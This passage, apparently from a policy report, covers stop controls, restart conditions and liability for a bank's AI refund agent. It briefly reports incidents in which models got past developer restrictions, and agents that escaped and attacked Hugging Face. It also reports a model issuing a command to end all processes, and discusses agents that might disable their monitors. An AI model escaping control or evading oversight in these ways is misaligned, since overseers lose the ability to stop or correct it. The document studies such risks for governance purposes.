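Making the halt instant would prevent four of the agent's roughly 316 decisions, while halving the investigation time would prevent 104. If staff had no authority to stop the agent and took two hours to find a manager who did, the agent would make about 833 decisions in the meantime. If a faulty update made one decision in ten wrong, about 83 of those would be wrong, compared with fewer than one during a 35-second halt.

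The overseer should therefore be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. She will sometimes stop it needlessly. A half-hour stop delays about 208 decisions, which is annoying but easy to put right. Restarting can do more damage, so it should require two people, one from outside the refunds team.

### How to stop an agent safely

A stop control that only ends the agent's program can leave payments half finished and other agents running. Before launch, the bank should write down its shutdown sequence and practise it.

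The payment software should first refuse all new requests from the agent's identifiers. The bank then revokes the agent's credentials, so that a forgotten copy can't reach the customer database either. But if a receiving system checks only the expiry time, a credential valid for 15 minutes can keep working for up to 15 minutes after the bank revokes it.

The bank should then deal with the open cases. If the agent spends 24 seconds on each case, about three are in progress at any moment. If large refunds wait half an hour for approval, about eight more are in the reviewers' queue. The bank should finish a case if the payment has gone out but the customer's account doesn't yet show it, cancel a case that hasn't reached the payment stage, and have a person decide the rest.

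Every refund also needs its own reference number, which the payment software accepts only once. If the bank stops the agent after it sends 140 euros but before the log records the payment, the claim will still appear unpaid when the agent restarts. The agent will then try to send the money again, but the payment software will reject the repeated reference number.

The stop has to reach any agent that the refund agent has called. The fraud-checking agent belongs to another firm, and it may have permission to read a customer's claim or have a task waiting in a queue. If its permissions depend on the refund agent's credential, they should lapse when the bank revokes that credential. The bank also has to tell the other firm which tasks to drop, using the shared case numbers in the logs. Scheduled jobs are easy to forget, so an agent that set a reminder on Monday to "retry failed payments on Thursday"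 may start running again after everyone believes it has stopped.

Finally, customers still need their refunds during a stop. If the bank has 20 trained people available who can each handle 120 cases a day, they can decide 2,400 of the 10,000 daily cases, and the backlog grows by 7,600 a day. If ordinary software can also settle 6,000 simple cases under fixed rules, such as exact duplicate charges, the backlog grows by only 1,600 a day. The bank should check these figures before it relies on a stop control, because managers will hesitate to use it if they know it will create an unmanageable backlog.

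Delay can also be illegal, because EU payment law normally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Staff should therefore handle those cases first, then large refunds and customers in financial difficulty.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would rather not build agents that might be impossible to stop. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, then at Hugging Face, argue that the risks to people increase as people give agents more control. They rank systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and, higher still, controls its own sequence of steps. At the highest level, it can write and run new code beyond constraints that people set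 in advance.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how greater autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy, accuracy and trust. Autonomy can bring benefits, but it also makes existing weaknesses more dangerous. A false statement does much more harm if the system acts on it than if it only appears on a screen. An agent that can run any code it writes might also override the controls people rely on to stop it. The paper cites a warning from 1980, when American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems. It recommends continuing to develop semi-autonomous agents, with clear levels of autonomy and reliable human control.

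One reply is that refusing to use AI has drawbacks too. The Financial Stability Board notes in its June draft that institutions that don't adopt AI may be less able to monitor and manage risks such as fraud. If criminals run automated attacks overnight, a bank whose fraud system can't act until a clerk arrives in the morning will lose money that a more autonomous system would have saved.

The Board's principle of proportionality suggests another argument against a ban based only on autonomy. The Board recommends stronger practices for large institutions and critical functions, and lighter ones where less is at stake. Such a ban would treat an agent that writes and runs code on an isolated computer, using invented data, the same as one with a bank's live credentials, even though the first can do far less harm.

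Stopping an agent can also cause harm, and if customers have come to depend on the agent, stopping it may hurt more people than the fault would have. Even an hour without an agent that blocks fraudulent payments could be costly. This also supports Mitchell and colleagues' caution, because the more a bank depends on an agent, the harder it becomes to use the stop control. It is easier to refuse the deployment before that dependence exists.

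The replies are convincing against a general ban on high autonomy, but they don't address the worry about agents that can escape control. The fraud system can act at night within a fixed list of actions and still obey a stop order. Its claimed benefits don't depend on its being able to change its own permissions or disable its monitor. The July and September incidents, in which models got past restrictions that their developer had relied on, make the worry about escape more credible than it was in early 2025.

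A supervisor can turn the argument into a narrower rule without defining "fully autonomous". It should refuse any deployment in which the agent can change its own limits, or in which the bank has not shown in a drill that it can stop the agent and everything the agent has started. Under this rule, the supervisor could approve the refund agent but would refuse a coding agent with unrestricted access to the bank's live systems.

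### Conditions for a restart

Before a suspended agent returns, the bank should have found the cause and tested the correction. The return itself should happen in stages.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a restart of this kind. During limited use inside the company, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. To check the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

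One of those "low-severity" misses shows why someone else should grade them. The model issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on that machine. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the command timed out and never ran, but on a bank's live server the same command might have interrupted payments. A supervisor should grade a failure by the harm it could do where the agent will work.

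Finding the cause means explaining both why the agent went wrong and why nothing stopped it. In September, OpenAI had to close a gap in its network and repair a shutdown that hadn't worked. A bank that corrects the refund agent's instructions after 800 wrong payments still has to find out why the alarm didn't go off for two hours. The bank can check its explanation by reintroducing the suspected cause in a test copy. If the failure doesn't return, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

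Even if nobody finds the cause, the agent can return to a smaller role if a separate barrier would prevent the same harm whatever caused it. After an unexplained leak, for example, the bank could restrict the database to returning only the logged-in customer's records, then confirm with direct requests that it refuses to return any others. If no such barrier exists, the function should stay off.

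The corrected agent should pass the cases it failed before and new ones that the software firm has not seen. The bank must also retest the cases the agent used to handle correctly, because an agent that now refuses every doubtful claim will look safe but treat honest customers badly.

The rarer the failure was, the longer each stage should last. Suppose the agent leaked records in one case in 1,000. The bank needs about 3,000 cases without a leak to say with 95% confidence that the rate is now lower (the 3/n rule). That takes six days if the agent handles 500 cases a day in the first stage and software checks every case for leaks. It would take two months at 50 cases a day, so a stage can be too small to be informative.

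According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI made the first version of its new controls deliberately strict and later adjusted them to reduce needless interruptions. The company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since limited use resumed. Starting with strict controls and relaxing them later is sensible, but each relaxation could bring the fault back. The supervisor should agree in advance which results would justify relaxing a control and who may approve it.

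After three days' suspension and six days at 500 cases a day, the bank with the fixed-rule software would have about 11,400 claims waiting. It should release them to the agent over a week or more, starting with the customers who have waited longest, and keep the extra staff until the backlog has gone. Its managers will want to give the agent all the claims on the first day of full service, but that would test a repaired agent under a load it has never handled and could fill the reviewers' queue when careful review matters most.

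## Deciding who answers for harm

The money the refund agent wrongly paid out may be gone even after the agent is back at work and the supervisor is satisfied. Someone has to bear the loss, and that may not be the firm that broke the supervisor's rules.

### Breaching a duty and owing compensation

A firm can breach a supervisory duty without harming anyone. If the bank keeps no logs, the supervisor can fine it even if every refund was correct, and the fine goes to the state. Compensation goes to whoever suffered the loss, and a firm can owe it even if it followed every rule. The EU AI Act gives injured people no general right to compensation, so they must rely on other law. For example, a customer whose records the agent leaked can claim under data protection law.

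Supervisors also have good reason to care who pays compensation. A bank that can pass every loss to its integrator has little reason to check the integrator's work, and a large claim could bankrupt a small supplier on which ten banks depend. A supervisor's findings can also affect court cases, because courts often treat a breach of a safety rule as evidence of carelessness.

### Four routes to compensation

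| Route | What the claimant must show | If nobody intended the agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A firm took less care than it reasonably should have, and this caused the loss | The court examines earlier human choices, such as releasing an update untested |
| Product liability | A defective product caused a kind of damage that the law covers | Intention and care don't matter |
| Contract | The other firm broke a promise | A promised result is enough; a promise of reasonable care leads back to fault |
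| Responsibility for others | Someone acting for the firm did wrong in that role | An employer answers for a clerk's careless mistake; how far this extends to software is unsettled |

A claimant can sue on several legal grounds at once. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit combines negligence, which is a form of fault, with strict liability, which requires no fault.

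Fault-based liability is the hardest route to compensation when an agent does something unexpected. If all four firms took reasonable care and the agent still paid the wrong person, nobody was at fault, so whoever lost the money bears the loss.

Rules that make one party responsible for another's actions are hard to apply to AI agents, although they look like a natural fit. An employer's responsibility normally depends on the employee having done something wrong, but an AI agent is not a legal person and can't owe a duty or be sued. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging AI by objective standards of conduct, so that its lack of intentions doesn't excuse the people who use it.

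### Blaming the AI

Air Canada tried a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, a passenger could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying the ticket. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

A small claims tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer, whereas the refund agent makes payments. But the reasoning applies easily to a bank, which chooses its agent just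 as an airline chooses its chatbot.

California has put a similar principle into law. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers all four firms behind the refund agent. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and other defences remain. The integrator could argue, for example, that the bank had ordered the permission that caused the loss, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

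### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault, and it explicitly treats software, including cloud software, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December.

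Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Pure financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination don't qualify on their own. The bank therefore can't use the Directive to recover a wrongful refund. PocketOS couldn't have used it to claim for its deleted database either, even under the new dates, because PocketOS is a company and used the data for work. Most complaints about a credit-scoring agent would also fail.

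If a personal agent deletes a customer's family photos while tidying her laptop, she can claim compensation from the agent provider. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, she can also claim from the model developer as the maker of a component, and either firm may have to pay the full amount. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from the provider's instructions. If the customer can restore the photos for free from a backup, she has probably suffered no material loss.

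The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A firm that builds such software into a commercial agent is still liable for the software's defects.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an agent worked well in January but an update the manufacturer controlled made it delete photos in March, the manufacturer is liable as if it had sold the agent with that defect.

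Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Product safety law decides what counts as substantial. If it sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. An integrator that adds a file-deletion tool could meet this test, but if the provider authorised the tool, the change was within the provider's control. Merely making it technically possible to connect the tool doesn't count as authorising it.

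A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to make the evidence understandable, which would matter if that evidence were a log with 40,000 lines of tool calls.

**Presumptions.** The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The second presumption covers products that lack logging required by law, so a provider that omits it may have to prove that its agent was safe. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if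 the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

If an attacker plants a command that exploits a defect in the agent, the attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

The most uncertain defence frees a manufacturer from liability if the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product would not have revealed the defect. Agent providers will probably argue that no known test could have predicted a particular failure. But the Directive's preamble states that a firm which designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Courts will have to reconcile this statement with the defence. Member states can also remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

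### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany published its law on 27 October, while Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Injured people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian claimant may have to rely on the old law for a while, which courts would interpret as far as possible in line with the Directive.

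A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The withdrawal most affects rejected loan applicants and others whose losses fall outside the product rules, because they still face 27 different national laws on fault.

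The idea of AI liability rules has returned since the summer's incidents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new legislation. But *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist groups disagree about reviving the rules.

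### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

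In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices in question. The suit is therefore closer to enforcement by a regulator than to a claim by a victim. Hugging Face would have to seek compensation separately.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and reports it has produced since. Pointing to other laboratories' problems does little to rebut the claim that OpenAI's own test environment was badly built, but it could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal at the time.

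The case is at an early stage, and no court appears to have ruled on Bonta's accusations by early December. He repeated them in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### One wrongful payout with three causes

Suppose a customer falsely claims that a car dealer charged her 50,000 euros twice. The bank's refund agent pays her, and she withdraws the money and disappears. The bank has lost its own money, so product liability rules don't apply, and who bears the loss depends on the firms' contracts and national law on fault. If the money had come from another customer's account, the bank would have had to repay that customer before arguing with its suppliers over the loss.

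**A faulty model update.** In the first version, the updated model mistakes a temporary hold on the card for a second charge. The reviewer sees two charges listed and approves the refund. The version records show which model ran, and rerunning the case several times on the old and new models can show whether the update caused the mistake. Whether the software firm was at fault then depends on its test results. If they showed more false duplicates and the firm released the update anyway, it probably owes the bank most of the loss. A court might leave 30% of the loss with the bank because its reviewer approved the refund, so the software firm would pay 35,000 euros and the bank 15,000.

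If none of the tests found a problem and the software firm promised only reasonable care, the bank probably bears all 50,000 euros. The software firm can try to make the model developer reimburse what it pays, but it may recover little under the developer's standard terms.

**Excessive permissions.** In the second version, the integrator gave the agent a credential for the bank's general payment tool, which has no 200-euro limit, so no reviewer saw the claim. The decisive records are the approved specification and the history of who requested, granted and checked each permission. If the bank never approved this permission, the integrator probably pays. But if the contract caps the integrator's liability at 30,000 euros, the bank loses 20,000. Many legal systems don't let a firm rely on such a cap after gross negligence, so a message showing that the integrator ignored a warning could help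 the bank recover that 20,000 euros.

If a manager at the bank approved the permission without reading it, the integrator will argue that the bank accepted the risk. A court could well divide the loss between the bank and the integrator.

In the third version, the bank switched off human approval for large refunds to clear a backlog. The settings history shows who switched it off and when, and the software firm's instructions show whether it had told the bank to keep it on. The bank probably bears the whole loss. It can argue that a good agent would have rejected the claim anyway, but the software firm will reply that it designed the agent to work with a reviewer. The supervisor may also act against the bank and the responsible senior manager, even though no customer lost money.

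### Clauses that push losses onto the weaker party

Large suppliers often cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the past year. Suppose a faulty model causes 900,000 euros of wrong refunds across ten banks, and the software firm pays the model developer 60,000 euros a year. If the banks recover everything from the software firm, the firm can recover only 60,000 euros from the developer under such a cap. It bears the other 840,000 euros, even though it could neither see nor repair the fault.

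A large bank can do the same to a small integrator by demanding unlimited compensation. This protects the bank less than it appears to, because an integrator with 300,000 euros in assets can't pay a claim for two million.

The Product Liability Directive forbids clauses that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. It allows a manufacturer that uses a small software maker's component to agree not to reclaim compensation from that software maker. Beyond the Directive, firms can mostly allocate losses among themselves as they like, although courts in some countries strike down unfair standard terms between businesses.

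Customers can be the weakest party when an AI agent causes harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. The bank has a point, since it can't inspect every agent its customers choose, but most customers can't inspect them either. The EU's product rules also wouldn't make the agent's seller pay for lost money. A European bank's right to refuse a refund would depend partly on whether the customer had legally authorised the payment, which is unclear when she authorised the agent but not that payment.

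A supervisor can ask the bank to compare each firm's share of the loss with that firm's ability to prevent it. The integrator should bear a meaningful share of losses caused by the permissions it sets, up to an amount it can pay.

### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance can make that amount larger. The refund agent's daily limit allows 180,000 euros of unapproved payments, so an integrator that serves ten such banks could face claims of 1.8 million euros from a single day's errors. A supervisor can have the bank check that the integrator's policy covers claims of that size. Insurers may also ask for evidence of good controls, such as planted-error tests, before they offer a lower premium.

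Existing insurance policies may not cover harm caused by an agent. A crime policy may cover losses when a fraudster deceives an employee, but the agent isn't an employee. A cyber policy may cover only break-ins, and here the agent used permissions it had. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice aimed at German insurance brokers, warns that the new product liability law may also create gaps in firms' cover. Brokers profit from selling extra policies, but the warning is plausible because older policies may not have been written to cover claims for destroyed data. In the United States, the insurance data company Verisk introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, which insurers can add to standard liability policies.

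Insurers prefer losses that happen independently. A single model update can harm every customer on the same day, so an insurer that covers 500 banks that use the same agent has in effect taken on one large risk. Insurance can also make firms careless, so insurers usually make the customer pay the first part of each loss.

### Strict liability or detailed rules

Some economists and lawyers would rely less on detailed rules and make firms pay for the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. The European Union calls liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. The incentive argument is that firms know their agents better than any supervisor does. Suppose a monitor costs 30,000 euros a year and would prevent 50,000 euros of losses. A firm that pays for every loss will buy it without being told. A firm that only has to follow rules may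 wait until a rule requires one, and a firm liable only for fault may wait until courts consider it careless not to have one.

Strict liability also affects how widely firms use an agent. Under a fault rule, a careful firm pays nothing for accidents that happen despite its care, so it has little reason to avoid using the agent for tasks where even careful use does more harm than good.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) explains that liability works less well when firms can't pay for the harm or can expect to escape a lawsuit. If a developer with 5 million euros in assets creates a 1% chance of 1 billion euros in damage, the expected harm is 10 million euros, but the developer expects to pay only 50,000 euros. If an agent underpays 10,000 customers by three euros each, few will notice or sue.

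Another objection to strict liability is that a firm pays for all the harm its agent causes but receives only part of the benefit, so it might withdraw an agent that does more good than harm. Choosing who should be strictly liable is also harder when four firms divide the work. The bank has less reason to keep its checkpoint if only the model developer pays, and the developer has less reason to test its updates if only the bank pays.

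There is a good case for holding the bank strictly liable for ordinary refund errors, because it is easy to identify and can afford the losses. Harm that nobody can trace or pay for needs rules that apply before deployment, such as compulsory logs and stop controls.
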